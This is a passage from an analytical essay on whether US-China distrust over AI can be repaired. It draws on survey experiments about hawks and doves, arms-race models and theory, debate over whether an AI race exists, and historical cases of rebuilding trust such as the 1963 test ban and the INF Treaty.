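These experiments measured reputations for resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a crisis, rather than for honesty. The two can differ, since a president who walks out of treaties may look both very resolute and very unreliable. People may also see honesty as a matter of personal character more than they do resolve. If so, a predecessor's reputation would affect a new leader less than one would expect from these results, but the experiments can't show whether this is the case.

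The evidence suggests that leaders who broke trust and remain in office will struggle to restore it. Lupton concludes in *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* that leaders acquire reputations mainly through their own statements and behaviour, even after accounting for the characteristics of their states. Once formed, these reputations are hard to change.

### The advantage of hawks

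A hostile record can also help a leader to make peace. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so when he opened relations with communist China in 1972, few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. Political scientists call this the hawk's advantage, where a hawk is a leader known for favouring military strength and confrontation over diplomacy.

The political scientists Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested for this advantage in a 2017 survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Participants read about a fictional president in 2027, described as either a hawk or a dove, who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. In half the cases, the president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing.

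Withdrawing troops increased disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points but of a hawkish one by only 12. The researchers then told participants how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both presidents lost support, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost some. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019), by the same researchers, gives two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Voters are more confident that reconciliation is wise when a hawk pursues it, and they come to see the hawk as a moderate.

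These results weaken the pessimists' argument because the leaders who did most to create distrust may be the ones who would lose the least support at home by making the risky gestures that would reduce it. But making peace was unpopular even for hawks unless it succeeded, so a hawk who wanted only to stay popular would usually do better to leave things as they were.

Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz have made the related argument that a dovish president has to offer senators more than a hawk would for their votes on arms control. Obama promised more money for the nuclear arsenal while he was seeking votes for New START. When Trump was preparing to meet the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in 2018, Mattes and Weeks thought he might have a hawk's advantage, but Kreps, Saunders and Schultz doubted it in an article published alongside theirs. Trump's meetings with Kim led to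 no agreement that limited North Korea's weapons. This shows that a leader also needs a response from the other side, though it doesn't settle who was right about American voters.

Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, therefore reversed the experiment and asked how Americans would respond to a foreign hawk. In two surveys of more than 2,000 people each, a fictional Russian president, described as either a hawk or a dove, closed either one or most of his country's military bases in the Arctic. Participants said whether the American president should close bases in return.

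Americans generally considered the hawk less sincere than a dove who made the same gesture. When the United States had the stronger position in the Arctic, they were also less willing to reciprocate the hawk's gesture than the dove's, whether he closed one base or five out of seven. When Russia had the stronger position, reciprocating was very unpopular unless Russia closed seven of its nine bases, which reversed the local balance of power. That was also the only case with Russia stronger in which the dove received more support than the hawk.

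Mattes and Weeks expected hawks to close the gap with doves by making larger concessions, but hawks did not. The calculations with Bayes' rule suggest one reason. If observers give the hawk a 5 per cent chance of being trustworthy and the dove 20 per cent, a small concession leaves them 20 percentage points apart and a large one leaves them 37 points apart. A large concession helps both, but it helps the dove more because observers are less certain about him to begin with.

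A hawkish leader can therefore persuade his own voters more easily than a dove can, but he has more trouble persuading a rival. If Chinese officials react as these Americans did, they would be suspicious of an offer from Trump that American voters would accept from him but not from a dove. Xi would face the same suspicion from Americans if they see him as a hawk. The participants were ordinary citizens responding to a short story, although Mattes and Weeks found little reason to think American political elites would react differently.

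### What a change of leader costs

The claim that the same leaders will be in power is most plausible for the next few years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the American constitution bars him from being elected again. China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so Xi can stay for as long as his party supports him, and Russian law allows Putin to remain president until 2036. If governments have to agree on rules for AI before 2029, these three men will probably still be in power. If they have longer, a new American president could begin without part of the bad record.

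But a successor could break that president's promises, just as one could break those of earlier presidents. Suppose a new president makes a sacrifice to show good faith, and China's estimate of the chance that he is trustworthy rises to 69 per cent. If China thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the next president will keep the agreement, the chance that it will survive both presidencies is 0.69 × 0.6, or about 41 per cent, well below the two-thirds threshold in the earlier game.

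A fresh start for each leader also weakens the motive to keep promises. Renshon and colleagues note that if a reputation belonged entirely to the leader, a country could erase a bad one by replacing the leader, so it would have less reason to protect its reputation. Leaders near the end of their time in office have the least to lose. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, participants became significantly less willing to pass their money once they knew the round was the last, even though their partner had been returning $9 every time.

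There is little direct evidence on how much American political turnover worries China. Myrick and Wang, in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, ran a survey experiment in China on how perceptions of American political polarisation affect people's attitudes to Chinese foreign policy. The experiment tested the common belief that polarisation emboldens America's rivals, not whether Chinese negotiators expect the United States to keep its agreements.

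The two countries therefore have opposite problems. Xi may be in office for many years to keep a promise, but Americans who distrust him cannot expect a new Chinese leader soon. The United States changes presidents regularly, so a new one can make a fresh promise but will not be in office for long to keep it. Congress can make an agreement somewhat more durable by ratifying it or writing it into law, which would make it harder for a later president to abandon than the unratified Iran deal was. This protection is only partial, since Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty even though the Senate had ratified it.

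## Are arms races human-made, and does that mean they can be changed?

The pessimistic argument is about particular people, such as Trump, Xi and Putin, and whether they can mend what they broke. Optimists start from the race itself. Spelled out, Kennedy's remark that man can solve man-made problems contains an argument:

1. Arms races arise from what people believe and choose.
2. People can change whatever arises from their beliefs and choices.
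3. Therefore, people can change the AI race.

The premise about beliefs must mean that leaders in the same position, with the same rival and the same technology, could have believed and chosen differently. It would be trivial if it meant only that people build missiles and AI models. Many scholars of international relations doubt that leaders could have done so, because they think the position decides nearly everything. The premise about change needs a separate defence, because people can make something that none of them can change alone. People made English spelling, and most of those who have to learn it would like it to be simpler, but a writer who simplifies it on their own looks careless.

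### How states learn to be enemies

Alexander Wendt gave the classic defence of the premise about beliefs in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992). He agreed that states live in anarchy, meaning only that no authority stands above them, but denied that this forces them to distrust one another. He imagined two actors, Ego and Alter, meeting for the first time. Ego makes a gesture, perhaps by stepping forward or laying down a weapon. Alter guesses what the gesture means and responds, and Ego interprets the response. After many such exchanges, each has a settled view of itself and of the other as an enemy or a friend, and what each wants depends on these views. A state that has learned to see itself as the target of a hostile neighbour wants weapons, though it might have wanted an open border if the exchanges had gone differently.

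Wendt pointed out that similar weapons cause more alarm in some relationships between states than in others. British and Soviet missiles could both destroy American cities, but Americans worried little about the British ones.

One aggressive state might still force everybody else to arm. Wendt replied that this depends on when the aggressor appears. If the other states have already learned to trust one another, they may treat an attack on one as an attack on all; otherwise, each has to look after itself. The United States and China have dealt with each other for decades, and each interprets the other's new gestures in light of past ones. Wendt's account is therefore better at explaining how they might have avoided hostility than how they could end it.

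In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described how two states that want only security can misread each other. Leaders know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the rival knows it too. One of his examples is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who insisted that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev knew the United States was no aggressor. A leader who thinks this way sees a rival's build-up as a sign of ambition rather than fear, and builds up in response. The rival reasons in the same way. Jervis called this the spiral model, and contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is ambitious and takes concessions as weakness. A state that misjudges its rival can therefore make the conflict worse, either by arming against a frightened rival or by making concessions to an ambitious one.

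| | Rival is mainly afraid (spiral) | Rival is ambitious (deterrence) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats and a build-up | It arms further | It holds back |
| Concessions | It relaxes | It demands more |

Arguments about AI divide in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, but might start racing because Americans act as if it already were. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides are likely to disagree about who is ahead. This leaves more room for misperception than there was in the nuclear rivalry.

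### Two races that look the same

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had put the spiral into equations decades earlier. In a simplified version of his model, each state spends a basic amount, g, whatever its rival does, and adds a fraction, k, of what its rival spends:

spending = g + k × (rival's spending)

If g is 10 and k is 0.8 for both states, each ends up spending 50, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Of that 50, 40 is a reaction to the other side. If one state stops reacting and spends only its basic 10, the other falls to 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. One government's change of mind has then cut combined spending from 100 to 28, although that government has to accept being outspent.

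The result changes if the rival spends 50 out of ambition, regardless of what anyone else does (g = 50, k = 0). The first state still spends 50 in response, so both budgets are the same as before. But if the first state stops reacting, its spending drops to 10 while its rival's stays at 50.

Arms races driven by fear and those driven by ambition are both human-made, but a conciliatory government can unwind only the first kind. An observer could not tell from military budgets alone whether a rival was frightened or ambitious. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Leaders who do stop to think can lower k, the term for fear, but this may not lower g, the term for ambition, because a government may have thought hard about its ambitions and decided to keep them.

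### The realist reply

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that anarchy produces rivalry whatever states believe about one another. He compared states to firms in a market. Nobody orders a firm to cut costs, but firms that fail to cut them go bankrupt, and the survivors come to resemble each other. In the same way, states that neglect their defence suffer for it, and others learn from their example.

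John Mearsheimer's harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) was that even states that want only to be safe will seek as much power as they can get. He called this a tragedy because it can happen without anyone wanting it. His argument assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, and that states act rationally and want above all to survive.

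The assumption about intentions is the biggest problem for optimists. Washington could judge Xi's aims correctly and still worry about his successor's. The stakes may also rise even if leaders don't exaggerate them. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) expects AI to change what determines military power. A government that believes this will find it risky to hold back, however friendly its rival sounds.

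However, rivalry between states varies even though anarchy is constant. France and Germany have no authority above them in matters of war, yet neither arms against the other. A realist can reply that American protection has made it unnecessary. That is plausible, but it means that an alliance, which people arranged, can stop the rivalry that anarchy is supposed to produce.

Charles Glaser, himself a realist, challenged other realists' pessimism in *Realists as Optimists* (1994). He accepted that states must look after themselves, but argued that a build-up can make a state less safe by frightening its rival, so a selfish state should often prefer arms control. This supports much of what optimists want without relying on Wendt's claims about friendship and identity. The argument is stronger for a technology that could escape its owner's control, which is the danger behind Katzke and Futerman's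 case for restraint. Realists give good reasons not to rely on a rival's goodwill, but they do not show that every rivalry has to become an arms race.

### Is there an AI race, or only talk of one?

Some optimists about AI go further and deny that the two governments are racing for superintelligence. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) began the debate with *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which considered the dangers of an actual race and of describing AI development as one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict might become more likely. They also acknowledged that the language of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

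Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar passage, according to which the real race to AGI is mainly between companies headquartered in the United States.

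Much of the evidence for this concerns what China has and has not done. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to explore. The Chinese government has made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

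The missing computing project is better evidence than the wording of the plans, since a government racing in secret would not say so in its plans. But China may be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. If scarcity is the reason, China could stop holding back once its laboratories have more chips and money.

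American companies had reasons to exaggerate the threat from China. Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies cite national security to oppose domestic rules, and international agreements shrink to statements of principle.

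Verity Harding, who ran global public policy at Google DeepMind from 2016 to 2020, has made the fullest recent case against the language of an arms race. She led the anthology *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include the historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, a WIRED interview (Khalili, 2026), she says the language came partly from people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that democracies should therefore control it, and partly from people who wanted to avoid regulation and found China a useful "bogeyman". The launch of ChatGPT then coincided with a pandemic and the war in Ukraine, when governments were already thinking about borders and weapons.

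Harding regards competition between nations over AI as inevitable, according to the Bennett School (2026), the Cambridge institute that published the anthology. She objects to how the arms-race framing shapes that competition. She told Khalili that governments make the framing true by believing it, and that smaller countries that accept it make themselves one superpower's pawns. She also compares cooperation to a muscle that withers without use.

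Turobov (2026), the anthology's research lead, offers some evidence in *Beyond the AI arms race* that the arms race framing hides cooperation. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. They found that the bodies had arrived at similar priorities, including accountability, data protection and security cooperation, though by different methods. The researchers had expected the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to split them. However, a government can favour all of these priorities and still build the most powerful AI as fast as it can.

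### The evidence that the competition is real

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Axios later reported that Biden's senior officials privately explained every move as a way to stop China from winning at AI. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 calls it imperative that the United States and its allies "win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who note this in *Against racing to AGI*, do not think that a race to AGI has begun. In China, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they are pursuing AGI.

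The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that people are racing and say they are, but doubts that going fast is good even for those who do it. As her title suggests, two cities could compete in earnest to be the first to drag a wooden horse inside their walls, even if it was full of enemy soldiers.

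American policy has not been consistent, though. Rendall and colleagues observe that a government determined to win a race to superintelligence would be unlikely to have allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, even under conditions. Several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was close. David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, which is a contest for customers. According to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line and discoveries leak quickly to competitors. If that is right, a country that falls behind can usually catch up. People who expect AI to improve itself very rapidly have the most reason to race, because they think there is a finish line.

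The public record shows that the United States and China compete over AI, and that many American officials believe they are in a race. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence. It is also doubtful that the competition is an arms race in the strict sense, because companies would spend a great deal on AI for profit even if China did not exist. In Richardson's model, a large part of AI spending may belong to g, the term that does not depend on the rival's arms, rather than k, the strength of the reaction to them. Better relations between the governments would not change that part.

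A false belief about a rival's weapons can still start an arms race. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, the so-called "missile gap". In September 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States had. Kennedy's administration enlarged the American missile force anyway, and by the end of the decade the Soviet Union had built about as many missiles as the United States.

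Something similar may be happening with AI on a smaller scale. When the American action plan appeared, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line about a race for global dominance had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The causes also run in both directions, since mistrust between the two countries is supposed to explain the technology race, and Capri traces much of that mistrust to the race itself.

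### Human-made is not the same as changeable

The philosopher Ian Hacking examined arguments of this kind in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999). People who call something socially constructed usually first claim that it need not have existed, or need not be as it is. Many then claim that it is bad, and some add that we would be better off without it. Hacking kept these claims apart because each needs its own argument. Proving all of them would still not show that anybody can get rid of the thing now. He used the word "ironic" for the attitude of a person who sees that something is a product of history but finds that we cannot help treating it as part of the world.

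Hacking also asked whether people had constructed the idea of a thing or the thing itself. Altman's sales pitch and the Californian campaign are evidence about the idea of an AI race. Exposing the interests behind an idea, which Hacking called unmasking, weakens its authority without showing that it is false. A lobbyist who profits from fear of China may still be right about China. But Hacking also argued that classifying people can change them. An official who hears every day that his country is in a race may start to behave like a competitor, and after some years the idea describes him accurately. Proving at that point that the idea began as a sales pitch would not be enough to stop him.

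Wendt made much the same reservation about his own theory, and never claimed that a government could end a rivalry just by thinking about it differently. Once states have taught one another to be enemies, each faces real hostility from the others, and a state that ignores it gets hurt. Leaders and officials also grow attached to the roles they have played for years.

### How Sweden changed sides

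Driving on the left is a human-made rule. Nothing in nature favours it, and every driver could in principle stop following it tomorrow. But a Swede who moved to the right on 2 September 1967, the day before the whole country switched, would have risked a crash. On a road with room for two lanes, a driver is safer on the right only when more than half of the oncoming drivers also keep to the right. Persuading everybody that the right was better would not have been enough, because each driver also had to believe that the others would switch at the same time.

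Sweden had good reasons to switch to driving on the right. Its neighbours Norway and Finland already did, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. Even so, 83 per cent of voters rejected the change in a referendum in 1955. Parliament approved it anyway in 1963 and set up a commission to prepare it. Workers altered about 360,000 road signs, and the commission ran a publicity campaign that made almost everyone aware of the date. Early on 3 September 1967, the authorities kept most traffic off the roads. At ten to five, the remaining drivers stopped, crossed slowly to the right and waited until five o'clock before driving on.

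The change lasted because any driver who went back to the left would have put himself in immediate danger, in full view of everyone. An agreement to restrain AI would have this advantage only if each state preferred to hold back whenever its rival did. If a government would rather race alone, it would still gain by breaking the agreement, even if every state had agreed to start at the same time.

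### Moving together without a parliament

The Swedish parliament could impose the change on a public that had voted against it. No such authority exists above the United States and China, but each government has authority over the companies in its own country. If the fiercest race is between American companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks, Washington could set common limits for most of the competitors, and none of those companies would have to slow down alone. Belief in a race with China has helped to prevent such limits, even if that race is largely imaginary. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

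Between states, a treaty can do part of a parliament's work. Governments often write treaties that bind nobody until a certain number of states have ratified, so that no state has to go first, but this can also let states block a treaty by staying out. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them never have. An AI treaty could begin with just the United States and China. They would have to bring in others eventually, because a survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, and the least careful project could cause a disaster for everybody.

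Each government would also have to expect the other to move, and to know that the other expected the same of it. Harding's complaint about language matters most here. In an assurance game, each side listens to the other for clues about what it will do, so talk of winning the race can lead both to race. Gentler words would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, so optimists who want governments to drop the word "race" are assuming that governments are in an assurance game.

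Finally, both governments need a reason to act. Rendall and colleagues argue that they share one, since neither would benefit from losing control of a superintelligent system. But the evidence that China is not racing weakens this reason as well as the case for alarm. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Leaders who see AI that way have little motive to race to superintelligence or to give anything up to prevent it.

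## How have hostile states rebuilt trust before?

In a race driven by fear, each government would rather let the other make the first concession, so often neither does. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* that one side take a small conciliatory step without waiting for a deal, announce it publicly and invite the other to reciprocate. If the other does, the next step can be larger. Osgood called this Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and hoped it would reverse the arms race.

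### Osgood's strategy, step by step

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules, and Bunn (2023), in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, explains how they fit together. A government that follows them acts roughly in this order:

1. It declares that it has adopted a policy of reducing tension.
2. It announces a particular step and then takes it. The step should be large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger the country's security.
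3. It invites the rival to respond with a step of the rival's own choosing. Osgood advised against specific demands, because a hostile government would probably think that they asked too much.
4. If the rival responds, it takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival does nothing, it keeps taking small ones for a considerable time.
5. If the rival does something aggressive, it hits back just hard enough to show that the policy is not weakness, and leaves room to continue.

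Osgood also wanted the steps to range over several fields, such as science, trade and disarmament. Announcing each step beforehand lets the rival check whether it is carried out as promised. Persistence matters because a suspicious government will find a year of concessions harder to dismiss as a trick than a single one.

If two players using Axelrod's tit for tat have both just raced, they will race forever, because each copies the other's last move. A GRIT player ends the cycle by holding back first.

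As Bidgood notes, the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well when the stakes are small will still do so when they are high. A state that plans to cheat once it wins a big concession has good reason to reciprocate small ones, so reciprocation can be weak evidence of trustworthiness. Suppose 90 per cent of trustworthy rivals and 80 per cent of untrustworthy ones would reciprocate a small concession. An observer who gave a rival a 20 per cent chance of being trustworthy should raise that only to about 22 per cent after it reciprocates.

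According to Bidgood, Osgood expanded his rules for GRIT to ten in 1980 and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. That makes GRIT safer to try, but it also makes each step less convincing as a sign of good faith, because the side taking it risks less.

### Does the strategy work?

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT with repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais, 1983) describes one experiment, in which 87 people, classified as cooperators or competitors, each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds. In the next ten, it either followed GRIT, played tit for tat or cooperated every time. Both groups responded cooperatively only to GRIT.

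Surprisingly, constant cooperation did no better than tit for tat. Players can easily exploit someone who never retaliates, and they struggle to understand retaliation that comes without explanation. GRIT combines stated intentions with some retaliation, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of its success came from the stated intentions.

States are also groups, and groups cooperate less than individuals in these games. Grantome, a database of research grants, summarises studies in which pairs of people mostly cooperated but pairs of groups mostly competed, partly because groups distrust each other more. *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested 32 groups and 32 individuals against programmed strategies, including GRIT and a competitive strategy that used its announcements to deceive. Both groups and individuals cooperated more with GRIT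 than with the other strategies. But these groups had no generals, allies or voters, and the GRIT program did what it announced.

Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* examines four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. It uses records of events such as threats, visits and agreements, scored from hostile to cooperative, to estimate how far each country's behaviour followed its own recent behaviour (bureaucratic routine) and how far it followed what the others had just done (reciprocity). Scholars disagreed about which of the two drove the great powers. *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991) criticises earlier studies for measurement errors and for neglecting China.

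Goldstein and Freeman found that governments reciprocated, but also that they had a strong tendency to repeat their own recent behaviour. Together, these findings support Osgood's advice to persist, as a simple example shows. Suppose a government's cooperativeness each month is 0.6 times its own level in the previous month plus 0.2 times its rival's, on a scale where zero is neutral. If the rival makes one gesture worth 10 points and stops, the government responds with 2 points the next month and 1.2 the month after, and the effect soon disappears. If the rival stays at 10, the response grows from 2 to 3.2 to 3.9 and approaches 5. A leader who gave up after a month would have seen less than half of the eventual response.

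A later article, *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), used the same evidence to build a formal model of relations between the United States and China. This kind of research records what governments did to one another, so it can detect cooperation but not trust. An outside event, such as a war elsewhere, could also make two rivals friendlier at the same time without either responding to the other.

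### Kennedy and Khrushchev, 1963

Kennedy and Khrushchev had both helped destroy trust. Kennedy sponsored a failed invasion of Cuba in April 1961. Khrushchev ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted since November 1958, and the Soviet Union conducted 31 tests within three months, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. In October 1962 American aircraft found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war.

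Khrushchev made the first move in the thaw, months before Kennedy's speech of June 1963, where accounts usually begin. On 19 December 1962 he wrote to Kennedy offering to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil to verify a nuclear test ban. According to Goodby, who worked on the test-ban talks for the American government, Khrushchev had the impression that an American negotiator had privately agreed to three (*The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*). But the United States had recently asked for twenty, and Kennedy believed the Senate would never accept two or three. Talks in New York collapsed in January, and Khrushchev was deeply offended. His concession had reduced trust because each side misunderstood what the other had offered.

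The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, revived the talks. In March 1963 he suggested to Kennedy that they send special envoys to Moscow, and the two leaders proposed this to Khrushchev in a joint letter in April. Khrushchev accepted on 8 May in a letter full of complaints. According to The Nation's *JFK's Presidential Courage*, Kennedy also used a private channel, the editor Norman Cousins, because he did not trust the State Department to handle the matter.

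Kennedy (1963) announced the Moscow talks on 10 June in *American University Commencement* and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The promise was easy to keep at first, since the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous autumn. The Soviet authorities stopped jamming American radio so that citizens could hear the speech, and printed it in full in the main newspapers. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech.

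On 2 July Khrushchev said he could accept a ban that left out underground tests. This removed the dispute over inspections, because instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space. He still refused to admit even one inspector. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003), he compared American assurances that inspectors would not spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Negotiators began in Moscow on 15 July with a draft that American officials had written a year earlier, and finished in ten days. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

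The sequence looks like GRIT, but Kennedy may not have been following that strategy. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* states that he knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy that someone in Michigan had sent him, but this does not establish that Kennedy read it. Khrushchev had also accepted the envoys a month before the speech, so the speech sped up a negotiation that was already under way.

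The treaty required little trust, but the steps that followed required more. Both governments announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear weapons material, along with modest troop withdrawals from central Europe. They consulted informally about these steps, but neither side verified what the other did. Khrushchev called this approach "a policy of reciprocal example".

By the autumn the thaw was slowing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approach of an election year. The Soviet Union had also begun offering its own initiatives, and Washington feared losing control of the process. Bunn thinks Etzioni overlooked further steps under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

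But to win his military chiefs' support for the treaty, Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese point out that testing continued underground for three decades, and that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban by ending the fallout that people could see and fear.

The pressure had come from several sources. According to The New York Review of Books, public fear of fallout would probably not have been enough without the shock of the missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race. Goodby also points to Macmillan's persistence and the widening split between the Soviet Union and China, which left Khrushchev facing two hostile powers at once.

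### Gorbachev and Reagan, 1985–1988

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. That November, American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and made the first large gesture. On 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited Reagan to do the same, but Reagan refused.

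Gorbachev continued the pause until February 1987 anyway, and let American scientists place seismic equipment near Soviet test sites, according to the encyclopaedia article *Arms Control*. Goldstein and Freeman described his approach as a super version of GRIT because he continued for so long with so little in return. In September 1986 his government also accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on Soviet territory, which earlier Soviet leaders had always refused.

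Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Gorbachev wanted to confine Reagan's planned missile-defence system to the laboratory. Gorbachev dropped this condition for intermediate-range missiles in February 1987, and they signed the INF Treaty on 8 December. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

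The treaty relied on inspection rather than friendship. Inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases, watched its missiles being destroyed, and could stay outside one of its missile factories for up to 13 years. Reagan repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" so often that Gorbachev teased him about it at the signing.

In May 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. When a reporter in Moscow reminded Reagan that month that he had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, he replied that he had been talking about another time. On 7 December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, without a treaty. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire, which are mainly useful for attacking. A government planning to invade Western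 Europe would not have given these up, and Kydd counts the announcement among the costly signals that changed American minds.

Unilateral steps then went further than treaties had. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered home most American tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, and had most of them destroyed. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever. But neither government could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished its own. Tactical weapons are also what DiNanno faulted New START for leaving out.

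### Personal bonds or economic decline?

Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) gives much of the credit to the meetings between the two leaders. Wheeler argues that a leader who already thinks his rival is aggressive will see a concession as a trick, so some trust has to exist before a signal such as a concession can create more. In his view, leaders who meet face to face can form a bond in which each sees the other as a human being with real fears and identifies with some of his interests. Each can then interpret the other's signals correctly. In the strongest form of this bond, a leader stops calculating the risk of betrayal.

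The theory helps explain why Reagan's opinion of the Soviet leadership changed faster than that of many of his advisers. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union for years, found Gorbachev underwhelming, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of Nitze's biography. Meeting an opponent evidently affects people differently. Reagan himself insisted on inspections to the end, so he was still weighing the risks.

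Wheeler's own comparison of cases also shows that a bond between two leaders offers little protection if one of them does not control his army. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore in February 1999 and agreed on steps to reduce nuclear risks. By May, Indian forces had discovered that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil, and the two countries fought a small war. How much Sharif had known about the operation is still disputed.

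Materialists think Soviet economic decline mattered much more than the leaders' feelings. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth made this argument in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the military consumed a far larger share of the economy than in the United States, and the country was cut off from the international networks of firms producing the newest technology. On this account, a Soviet leader of almost any temperament would have had to retreat, and Gorbachev's new ideas caught on because they fitted the circumstances.

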